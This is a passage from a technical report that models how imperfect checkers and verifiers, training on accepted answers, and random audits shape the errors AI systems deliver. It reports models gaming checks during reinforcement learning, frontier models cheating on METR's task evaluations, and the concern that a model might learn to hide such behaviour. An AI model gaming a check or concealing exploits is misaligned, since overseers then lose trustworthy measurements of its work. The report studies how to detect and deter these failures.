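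The early-stopping rule raised accuracy on the declining pairs from 4.9% to 8.6% at the largest budget. It left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%, and reduced cost by 28%. Most of the accuracy loss on the declining pairs remained, so with this reward model the rule is more useful for reducing cost than for improving accuracy.

### Selection rules that limit the damage

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on selected ones. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of its scores on ordinary output. In a threshold loop, the average size of the error among accepted answers is at most

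ε/√s = ε·√E[T].

In the worst case, all of the error falls on the accepted answers. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, their average error is then at most 0.2 for a loop that takes 4 attempts on average and 0.5 for one that takes 25. At 100 attempts the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible error on this scale.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no selection rule can avoid this kind of loss. They compare each practical rule with an ideal rule that may know the true quality of the answers. However many candidates a practical rule draws, in some case it falls short of the ideal by at least ¼·ε·√C. Here C is the ratio from the KL definition, without the logarithm, averaged over the ideal rule's answers. Only a more accurate reward model (smaller ε) or a generator that produces good answers more often (smaller C) can reduce this minimum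 loss.

Best-of-N achieves the best possible guarantee only under strict conditions and with a well-chosen N, and it can get worse beyond a critical N. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which achieves the best guarantee under weaker conditions and doesn't lose it as N grows. It balances the average score against a penalty for concentrating on answers that the generator rarely produces.

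*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives an explicit rule of this kind, for answers that have already passed another learned check. It first clips the scores to a fixed range and then multiplies the probability of each answer by

max(0, (score − λ)/β).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ are never delivered, and above λ the weight rises linearly with the score. No weight can exceed 1 + (width of the score range)/β. A retry loop can apply the rule by accepting each candidate with probability equal to its weight divided by this bound. The expected number of attempts then equals the bound, which is 11 for scores from 0 to 10 with β = 1. The penalty therefore limits both the selection pressure and the expected number of attempts.

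The rule can't detect exploits. In the exploit example, if scores above 4 count as 4, its precision is at most 49% for any β, compared with 58% for the best plain threshold. But it does protect against selecting too hard when the right threshold is unknown. Huang and colleagues found that on GSM8K maths problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while under InferenceTimePessimism it levelled off. The rule still requires choosing β, and a tuned best-of-N may do equally well.

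*From Curiosity to Caution* proves that pessimistic selection, with the right degree of pessimism, strictly improves on best-of-N when quality is a linear function of normally distributed features. The proof covers only this simple model, and choosing the right degree of pessimism requires knowing how uncertain the reward model is about each answer.

### When search discards every valid path

Some systems use a learned step verifier to guide a search. They generate several partial solutions, keep those with the highest scores, extend them, and repeat. If the search discards every valid partial solution in one round, extending the rest cannot produce a right answer.

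*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compared this kind of search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. The tests used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Guided search did better with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and eventually it did worse. The paper attributes this to verifiers ranking wrong partial solutions above valid ones, so that the search discarded every valid path. The problem was worse on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data.

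Extra samples can let exploits crowd out valid partial solutions. Suppose that a search keeps the four highest-scoring partial solutions at each stage, and that 1.8% of partial solutions are exploits that outscore every valid one. With 50 partial solutions, exploits take all four places only about 1% of the time. With 500, there are nine exploits on average, and they take all four places 98% of the time. Keeping a fixed share of the partial solutions, such as the top 10%, would leave room for valid ones, but extending all those kept would take more computation.

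## A model trained on what its checker accepts

So far, p and f have been fixed for a given task because the generator did not change as the loop ran. They change when the generator adapts to the checker. Within one task, this can happen when the harness gives the generator the reason its last attempt failed. Across many tasks, it happens when developers train the generator on answers the checker accepts. The generator may get better at the task, at passing the check, or both, and the loop needs fewer attempts in each case.

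### Retries that see why the last attempt failed

An error message can help a model fix its program, which raises p. But the model may fix only the case the message describes, which raises f. Suppose τ = 1, each attempt costs 1, and feedback raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 and f from 0.05 to 0.3. The table compares loops that run at these rates throughout. D is again the cost of discovering a wrong delivery.

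| | Attempts per acceptance | Precision | Expected cost of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 4.2 | 83% | 5 + 0.2D |
| With feedback | 1.7 | 69% | 2.5 + 0.45D |

In this example, feedback halves the number of attempts per right answer but nearly doubles the share of delivered answers that are wrong. It is worth using only if D is below 10. In general, feedback improves precision only if it multiplies the generator's odds of being right by more than it multiplies f. Here it multiplies the odds by 2.7 and f by 6.

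There is little direct evidence on how much feedback raises f. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which an automated attacker tried to get wrong patches past the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could iterate. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, and unlike the attacker, an ordinary generator isn't designed to fool the tests.

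When feedback includes the right answer, comparing final answers is useless as a check, because the generator can copy it. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, used this kind of feedback to produce training data. They showed a model its failed solution to a maths problem together with the correct final answer, and asked for a new solution. They then removed the final answer from the new solution and kept the reasoning only if the model could derive the answer from it again. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on these corrections averaged 22.2% on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 21.0% without this check, and 18.0% when the corrections were written without access to the failed attempt.

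### Repeated training on accepted answers

A simple model shows how training can change p and f. In each round, the generator answers a task many times, and developers discard the answers the checker rejects and train the generator to reproduce the rest in the same proportions. Right answers pass with probability τ, exploits always pass, and other wrong answers never pass.

Let p_n and e_n be the shares of right answers and exploits after n rounds. The checker accepts right answers in proportion to τp_n and exploits in proportion to e_n, so

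p_(n+1) = τp_n/(τp_n + e_n) and e_(n+1) = e_n/(τp_n + e_n).

Dividing the second by the first gives

e_(n+1)/p_(n+1) = (1/τ) · e_n/p_n.

The ratio of exploits to right answers therefore grows by a factor of 1/τ each round. The table shows the result for p = 0.2, an exploit probability of 0.01 and τ = 0.8. The last column uses the formula from "The retry loop and its expected cost" with c = 1 and D = 20, and excludes the cost of training.

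| Rounds | Right answers | Acceptance rate | Attempts per acceptance | Attempts per accepted right answer | Expected cost of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.17 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.86 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 14 | 47% | 0.91 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 31 |
| 20 | 19% | 0.96 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 115 |

The first round removes the ordinary wrong answers, which made up 79% of the output, and leaves only right answers and exploits. Every later round discards a fifth of the right answers and none of the exploits. Exploits are the majority after 14 rounds, and after 20 the generator is right less often than before training.

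The acceptance rate alone shows steady improvement, but the expected cost of a right answer is lowest after one round and is back at its starting value after seven. Measuring that cost requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

The false-acceptance rate, f, rises even more abruptly, from 1.25% (0.01/0.8) to 100% after one round, because every remaining wrong answer is an exploit. This happens even though the checker is the same.

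Training for n rounds gives the same mix of answers as requiring the original generator's answers to pass n independent runs of the checker. The exploits are the blind spot described in "Answers checked several times by language-model judges", where too many checks also made accepted answers worse. With the original generator, 14 checks would take 53 attempts per accepted answer, which would discourage anyone from running that many. The trained generator produces the same mix with one attempt per answer.

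### What makes exploits grow

In a loop with f = 0, false rejections only make the loop take longer, but here they cause exploits to take up a growing share of the output. If τ were 1, exploits would stay at 4.8% of the output, and at τ = 0.99 they would take about 300 rounds to become the majority. Making exploits a hundred times rarer at the start would only delay their becoming the majority from round 14 to round 35.

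As with repeated checks, the harm depends on the checker rejecting right answers at random. If it always rejects the same fifth of them, such as those in a particular format, the generator stays at 94% correct after the first round.

Each training round multiplies the odds of an exploit relative to a right answer by φ/τ, where φ is the probability that the checker accepts the exploit and τ is the probability that it accepts a right answer. The exploit therefore becomes more common relative to right answers only if the checker is more likely to accept it. At φ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, the factor is 0.625, so the exploit gradually disappears.

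Ordinary false acceptances are much less harmful than exploits. If every wrong answer passes with probability f, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by τ/f. With f = 0.2, the checker's initial false-acceptance rate is 16 times that of the checker with exploits, but the share of right answers still rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and 94% in three rounds and then approaches 100%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the checker's verdict serves as a reward, and each update makes answers that scored above the average for their task more likely. If w is the share of wrong answers, their approximation is

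dw/dt = −η · (τ − f)/σ · w²(1 − w)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers disappear if τ is above f and take over if τ is below f. As long as τ stays above f, errors affect only the speed of learning. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python, with artificial errors in the rewards, showed the same boundary at τ = f.

Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong answers have the same f, which excludes exploits. But they note that even if the rates drift, the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment. In the example with exploits, τ − f falls from 0.79 to −0.2 after one round, which matches how accuracy first rises and then declines.

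### What the model leaves out

A training round uses a finite number of answers, so it can miss rare ones. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts is missing from a batch of 1,000 about 90% of the time, and it then never reappears in the model. Correct answers to hard tasks can disappear in the same way.

In real training, learning from one task also changes how a generator answers others, so it can regain an answer it had stopped producing. This effect matters most for exploits that work on many tasks. If a generator solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts and produces an exploit once in 100, over 99% of the answers accepted in the first round are exploits. Training on them can lead the generator to use the exploit on easier tasks too. A generator may also start producing exploits that it never produced before training, which the simplified model doesn't allow.

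The large gain in the first round may not carry over to new tasks either. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own programs, one per problem, that had all passed their improved tests. On 105 new problems, its first-attempt success rate fell from 38.5% to 36.0%, while the share of problems it solved within ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 60.0%. Training on rejected programs was worse by both measures, at 34.0% and 54.9%, so the tests did pick out better training data.

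### False acceptances in the training data

Developers who want training data for hard problems have to allow more attempts, and a solution accepted after many failures is less trustworthy. Rao and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B, which answered each maths problem up to eight times. The checker compared only the final answer with the reference. Three mathematicians with doctorates then graded 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from.

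| Attempts needed to get both an accepted and a rejected answer | Accepted solutions judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be. "Wrong" includes solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so a user who needs only the answer would count fewer errors. Two language-model judges also found more errors in the harder groups, but they marked only 7–12% of solutions wrong in the easiest group and 13–24% in the hardest. Filtering the training data with either judge would have left many of the wrong solutions in.

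Rao and colleagues then trained models for four rounds, each time making an accepted answer more likely than a rejected answer to the same problem. With 16 attempts per problem, Llama 3.1 8B reached 21.5% after the first round and declined to 20.7% by the fourth, still above the untrained model's 17.9%. With two attempts it ended at 21.7%, and with two attempts plus corrections at 22.2%.

The paper attributes the decline to false acceptances on hard problems. The stronger Qwen3-4B didn't show this pattern. It started at 55.2% and ended at 56.7% with two attempts and 57.8% with 16. This may be because a weaker generator has more problems on which acceptances are mostly luck, but the gaps are only about a point and the comparison covers only two models.

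Another test with Llama used "0" in place of the reference answer on 20% of the problems. On these problems, the checker usually rejects right answers and can accept wrong ones.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| 16 attempts | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 2 attempts plus corrections | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

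The model matched a corrupted label in 28.1% of cases with 16 attempts and 4.3% with two. But the version with two attempts lost far more accuracy, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the small number of usable examples it had to learn from. The result therefore supports their corrections better than it supports the claim that fewer attempts protect against bad labels.

### When reinforcement learning goes wrong

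In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. They rewarded the models using a checker whose errors they introduced and controlled, and measured true accuracy with a perfect checker.

Random errors by the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting right answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models stopped using that format. When the checker accepted every answer close to the right one, training plateaued. Within about 50 steps nearly all wrong answers passed, and a model learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward.

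Gupta and Joshi also had the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the models kept doing the arithmetic and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When the word came from programming, the models began writing code and inventing its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Very few wrong answers contained the programming word at the start of training, so a low initial f did not rule out this collapse.

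Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy depended on how common the word was at first and on how much reward it added. An error that occurred only half the time caused no exploitation, as the filtering model predicts when φ is below τ.

Unplanted errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge in which 94% of the outputs became the same empty phrase. With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on maths problems. They also report that models can learn gaming from examples. Researchers trained six models on demonstrations, 1.2% of which contained gaming. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to game the check within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the demonstrations, two of eight models learned to game the check, and their true performance stalled.

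The damage can be much milder with ordinary unit tests. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the same set of about 5,000 problems, once with the weaker TACO tests and once with HARDTESTS. On 105 new problems, its success rate with one attempt went from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO and to 39.4% with HARDTESTS. These changes amount to one or two problems. The gap was larger with ten attempts, where the model solved 57.1% after training with TACO and 64.8% after training with HARDTESTS.

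### When training still improves accuracy

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises and deliberately corrupted the rewards. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to the same problem. The score, mainly the share of tests passed, rose from 49% before training to 89% with clean rewards. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, though the uncertainty interval at the 20% rate ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

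Reversing a group reverses its update. If a share r of the groups is reversed, the average update is 1 − 2r times the clean one, which still points in the right direction when r is below one half. The reversals are also redrawn each time a problem comes up, so no wrong answer is consistently rewarded. An exploit is consistently rewarded, so this experiment provides little evidence about exploits.

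A model acting as the checker makes more persistent errors. In single runs, training reached a best score of 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90% with clean rewards. Training with the smaller judge was still far better than no training, but it achieved only about half of the possible gain.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of naturally occurring persistent errors. Zhang set the main comparisons and their pass marks before running the experiment, then trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy used the original three or so tests per task, and the other used about 100 extra tests instead. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the copy trained with the extra tests was only 0.2 points better,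 and the upper confidence limit for its advantage was 0.75 points. Both copies did better than the model before this training.

Zhang examined all 2,821 false acceptances and found that 48% were clearly wrong programs, while many of the others failed the extra tests for disputable reasons. But false acceptances didn't become more frequent during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and these differed from task to task, so there was no general trick for the model to learn.

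The filtering model also fits this result. A unit test usually gives the same verdict on the same program, so correct programs that pass once keep passing, and incorrect ones gain no advantage over them. Two other small models gave similar results. None of the trained models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, though, and a larger one might learn a trick that works across tasks.

Zhang also found a low-compute way to predict where the false acceptances would occur. Zhang ran 16 programs per task from the untrained model through both sets of tests. The share that passed only the original tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the later false rewards, so developers can find the worst tests before training begins.

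False rejections are easier to deal with than exploits. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes keeping a fast rule-based checker for maths answers and using a small language model to recheck answers the checker rejects. The paper uses these rechecks to estimate the false-rejection rate and correct the training updates. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from such corrections with real checkers. On MATH500, they cite false-rejection rates of 10.4% for a rule-based checker and 16.2% for a language-model judge. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while the judge accepted 33.6% of them, so replacing the rules with that judge would have made both kinds of error more common.

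Improvement during training doesn't always mean that the checker is good enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

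### Gaming by frontier models

Tests of finished models can measure how often they game checks, but developers rarely publish enough about training for outsiders to trace the gaming to a particular checker. Gupta and Joshi cite gaming rates between 0% and 22.3% across 13 frontier models on tasks in which an agent uses software tools and a script grades the result. Fixing weaknesses in the graders lowered the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks solved.

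OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a related tendency in coding tasks, where GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions the user hadn't asked for, although OpenAI describes the rates as low. Such actions don't necessarily involve gaming a test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a clear example of how gaming affects a measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

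| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 an estimate of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR doesn't consider this estimate robust, nor the two it got by counting cheating as success and by leaving out the cheating attempts. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success treats exploits as right answers. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the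 estimate.

If a model solves 30% of a set of tasks honestly, cheats on another 30% and fails the rest, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 43% when the tasks it cheated on are excluded, and 60% when cheating counts as success. The time horizon, the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, can change by much more. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate greatly changes the time horizon.

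METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to detect. It would be more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. In the filtering model, the kind of detector matters. A detector that catches each exploit 90% of the time, at random, lets exploits through less often than right answers, so they die out. A detector that always catches nine of ten kinds of exploit but never the tenth lets that kind through every time. If all ten kinds start out equally common, the tenth makes up the majority of answers after 24 rounds. Checking some accepted answers by a more reliable method can reveal exploits that the training checker misses ("Accepted answers audited at random").

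## Accepted answers audited at random

An audit is a second check on an accepted answer, such as an engineer reading a program that has passed its tests. It costs more than the verifier's check, and its result is treated as correct. Running the verifier again can repeat its mistakes, but an audit catches every wrong answer it is applied to. Suppose each audit costs A and a random share a of accepted answers is audited. When an audit finds a wrong answer, the loop resumes generating.

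Each attempt then costs c, plus a·s·A for audits on average. It delivers an unaudited wrong answer with probability f(1 − p)(1 − a), which does harm L. The loop ends unless the verifier rejects the answer or an audit finds it wrong, so each attempt ends the loop with probability s − a·f(1 − p). Dividing the expected cost of an attempt by this probability gives

expected total cost = [c + a·s·A + L·f(1 − p)(1 − a)] / [s − a·f(1 − p)].

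The table gives this cost for p = 0.5, τ = 0.9, f = 0.2, c = 1 and L = 20, where 18% of accepted answers are wrong.

| Share audited | Total cost if A = 2 | Total cost if A = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 25% | 5.29 | 5.81 |
| 50% | 5.10 | 6.20 |
| 75% | 4.89 | 6.63 |
| 100% | 4.67 | 7.11 |

As the audit rate a increases, the cost falls throughout one column and rises throughout the other. The cost always moves in a single direction because it is a ratio of two linear functions of a. Differentiating such a ratio cancels the terms containing a from the numerator, so the slope has the same sign at every audit rate. If the generator doesn't adapt, the lowest-cost policy is therefore to audit everything or nothing.

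Write q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, f(1 − p)/s, and C₀ for the total cost without audits. Auditing everything is cheaper when

A < q(L − C₀).

An audit finds a wrong answer with probability q. Finding one avoids the harm L but means starting over at cost C₀. In the example, an audit is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.64.

If every wrong delivery is eventually discovered at a cost D and has to be redone, an audit costing A is worthwhile when A < qD, where q is the probability that a delivered answer is wrong. In the opening section's example with f = 0.05 and D = 20, 83% of deliveries were wrong, so an audit is worth up to 16.6. At A = 5, auditing every delivery lowers the expected cost of a right answer from 199 to 130.

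### Auditing the doubtful answers

Auditing only some answers can minimize the expected cost if the verifier's score shows which ones are doubtful. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that can accept or reject an answer based on an easily obtained score, or escalate it to a more demanding check.

Suppose that the score w is calibrated, meaning that a share w of the answers with that score are right. Let a costly check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer X, and rejecting a right one Y. Accepting then has an expected cost of X(1 − w), and rejecting has an expected cost of Yw. The cheapest choice is to

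- reject if w is below 1/Y,
- accept if w is above 1 − 1/X,
- escalate in between.

The system rejects answers that score below 1/Y, accepts those that score above 1 − 1/X, and escalates the rest for a check. With X = 10 and Y = 4, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.9. If 1/Y is larger than 1 − 1/X, mistakes do too little harm to justify the check at any score. The upper threshold comes from applying the rule A < qD to each score separately.

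A verifier that gives every answer the generator's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The savings come from scores near 0 or 1, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

Real scores are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. It sends every answer between them, and a small random share of the others, to a stronger check. If that check finds a wrong answer above the accept threshold, the algorithm raises the threshold; if it finds one below, the algorithm lowers the threshold by a smaller step. The steps balance when a chosen share α of wrong answers scores above the threshold. A wrong answer that had a 10% chance of being checked moves the threshold ten times as far as one that was certain to be checked, because only about one in ten such answers is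 checked. Without the random checks, an accept threshold that was too low might never be corrected, because the wrong answers above it would not be checked.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of wrong answers accepted without a costly check stays below a target, α, plus a margin, and that the share of right answers rejected without one stays below a second target, β, plus a similar margin. The proof makes no assumptions about the tasks, the generator or the cheap verifier, but the margin is wide in short runs. If the random checks cover 10% of answers, the margin's main term at 95% confidence is 0.30 after 1,000 wrong answers and 0.03 after 100,000. With both targets at 5%, the measured error rates ended between 4.3% and 5.4%, much closer to the targets than the proof guarantees, although the step sizes differed between runs.

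The target α limits the false-acceptance rate, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong can still be high when right answers are rare.

One experiment used small Sudoku puzzles, with GPT-4o mini proposing one digit at a time.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Escalation, α = β = 0.01 | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Escalation, α = β = 0.05 | 42.1% | 2.06 |
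| Escalation, α = β = 0.10 | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 |

With the 1% targets, escalation avoided 46% of the full checks and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Fully checking a random 54% of the puzzles, and using scores alone for the rest, would take the same number of full checks but solve only about 39% of the puzzles. The scores therefore helped select which puzzles to check fully.

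The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in the MATH set, where escalation solved 60% with about 2 costly checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks. The cheap scores were less informative on these problems, where a right answer outscored a wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 88% on easy problems.

In both experiments, the costly check had access to the correct answer. A program compared each Sudoku digit with the solution, and GPT-4o compared each maths answer with a reference. The results show how many checks a good score can save, but a person without the answer would take longer over each check and might make mistakes.

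### How thorough each check should be

Another way to reduce false acceptances is to spend more on each check. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse this for a system that searches for new knowledge, keeps what its verifier accepts and retrains on it. Let p be the probability that a candidate is both right and new, U the probability that it is wrong, and c the cost of generation alone. They assume that spending v on a check gives a false-acceptance rate of

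f(v) = f₀ · (v/v₀)^(−k),

where f₀ is the rate at a reference cost v₀ and k sets how quickly errors fall. They then minimise the cost per discovery, counting each false acceptance as one discovery lost:

(c + v)/(τp − f(v)·U).

If checking is much cheaper than generating, the best amount to spend is approximately

v* = (k·f₀·v₀^k·U·c/(τp))^(1/(k + 1)).

With k = 1, this amount doubles whenever new right answers become four times as rare.

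The increase depends on the cost the formula assigns to a mistake. If each false acceptance instead has a fixed cost D, minimising the expected cost of a right answer gives the same expression with D in place of c/(τp). The NOVA rule therefore sets the cost of each mistake equal to the generation cost of one discovery, which rises as discoveries become rarer. If the harm from a wrong answer stays the same, rarer discoveries give little reason to check more.

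The ratio of discoveries to mistakes does matter when a system retrains on its discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues show that f must fall in proportion to τp to keep the share of new acceptances that are wrong below a fixed limit, unless wrong candidates also become rarer.

The approximation is least accurate when discoveries are rare, because the resources used for checking are then no longer small relative to those used for generating. For k = 1, f₀ = 0.1, v₀ = 0.01, U = 0.5 and c = 1, it gives 0.071 at τp = 0.1, close to the exact optimum of 0.076. At τp = 0.001, it gives 0.71, while the optimum is 1.37. Avestimehr and colleagues say that the rule isn't a universal optimiser and only shows the direction of the trade-off.

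### What a random sample measures

All these rules require an estimate of q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is a good reason to audit a few at random. The chance that m random audits find no errors is (1 − q)^m, which is below 5% when q is above 1 − 0.05^(1/m). This threshold is close to 3/m because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After m audits without an error, q is below about 3/m with 95% confidence.

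Three hundred audits with no errors put the limit at 1%, and showing that fewer than one accepted answer in a thousand is wrong takes 3,000 such audits. If m audits find one error, the limit is about 4.7/m. If they find two, it is about 6.3/m, which is 2.1% for 300 audits.

The required number of audits hardly depends on how many answers the loop accepts. For a million accepted answers, 300 audits is only 0.03%, but it can be enough to decide whether to audit every answer. For example, if an audit costs 2% of D, auditing every answer is worthwhile only when more than 2% of accepted answers are wrong, which is unlikely if 300 random audits find no errors.

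The sample of accepted answers has to be random, because auditing the lowest-scoring ones would overestimate the share of errors. It should also include answers accepted on retries, because the answers accepted from a single attempt per task underrepresent hard tasks. Estimating false rejections requires a separate sample of rejected answers.

The estimate no longer holds once the generator changes. In the repeated-filtering model from the previous section with τ = 0.8, if 20% of the generator's answers are right and 0.01% are exploits before training, an audit of 300 accepted answers at that point would find no exploits 83% of the time. After 35 rounds of training, however, exploits would make up most of the generator's output.

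### Audits as a deterrent

Audits can also prevent cheating by someone who expects them. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) trace the theory of inspection games to work on arms control in the 1960s. The theory now covers areas such as tax auditing and fare evasion.

Suppose that a contractor earns R for each accepted program. Honest work costs the contractor h and always passes. A fake that fools the tests costs nothing to make, but if an audit exposes it, the contractor loses the payment and a further P. Honest work earns R − h, and cheating earns (1 − a)R − aP on average. Honesty pays when

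a ≥ h/(R + P).

With R = 10, h = 3 and P = 20, auditing 10% of accepted programs is enough. Without the penalty it would take 30%.

Difficult work requires more audits. If an honest attempt earns the payment only with probability g, the condition becomes

a ≥ ((1 − g)R + h)/(R + P).

At g = 0.5, the required rate in the example rises from 10% to 27%.

These rates work only if the contractor believes the audits will happen. Once everyone is honest, each audit wastes money, so the auditor is tempted to stop, which makes cheating profitable again. If the auditor can't commit to a rate, the only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. The auditor audits with probability h/(R + P), which makes the contractor indifferent between honesty and cheating. The contractor cheats with probability A/L, which makes the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing,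 because an audit costs A and avoids a loss of L if it exposes a fake.

Each side's probability therefore depends only on the other side's payoffs. Rasmusen (2005) makes this point about such games in general in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*. A larger penalty P reduces the number of audits but leaves the rate of cheating at A/L. Kirstein similarly concludes that harsher punishment for doping in sport doesn't make athletes more likely to comply.

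Rasmusen uses tax audits to show the value of commitment. The tax authority chooses the audit rate and gains 4 if it prevents or catches cheating. Obeying the law costs a taxpayer 1. If an audit costs 2 and the fine is 10, the results are as follows.

| | Returns audited | Taxpayers who cheat | Authority's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| Commitment to audit every return | 100% | 0% | 2 |
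| Commitment to audit a random 10% | 10% | 0% | 3.8 |

The audit rate is the same in the first and last rows. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that this holds for a broad class of games in which the inspector benefits from compliance at that rate. At 10%, the taxpayer is indifferent between complying and cheating, but the authority can make compliance the better choice by auditing slightly more.

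A fixed budget of audits is easier to exploit than a fixed rate. In von Stengel's main model, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other player can see each one. When none are left, that player violates freely. With one inspection for ten periods and a penalty equal to the reward for a violation, the inspector should use it in the first period with probability 1/11. This probability rises to 1/3 if the inspection is still unused with two periods left. An auditor who decides separately about each accepted answer avoids the problem, because past audits then don't help predict the next one.

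In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two groups with different audit rates and fines, depending on their record. Compliance changed more gradually than the model of rational players predicted, so an audit rate just above the threshold may leave some cheating.

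### Audits during training

When developers train a generator on accepted answers, audits can reduce exploits even if the prospect of an audit doesn't affect what the generator produces. In the repeated-filtering model, an exploit always passes the checker, so it survives a round with probability 1 − a, while a right answer survives with probability τ. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of exploits to right answers by (1 − a)/τ, and the ratio falls when 1 − a is below τ.

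At τ = 0.8, the ratio falls only if the audit rate is above 20%. At a 30% audit rate, it halves about every five rounds. At 10%, exploits still take over, but after 26 rounds instead of 14.

Reinforcement learning allows a penalty as well. If acceptance earns a reward R and an exposed exploit receives −P, an exploit earns less on average than a right answer when

a > (1 − τ)R/(R + P).

This is the contractor's condition with g = τ and h = 0. False rejections replace the cost of honest work as the reason a right answer is less rewarding than an exploit. With τ = 0.8 and P = 2R, an audit rate of 7% is enough.

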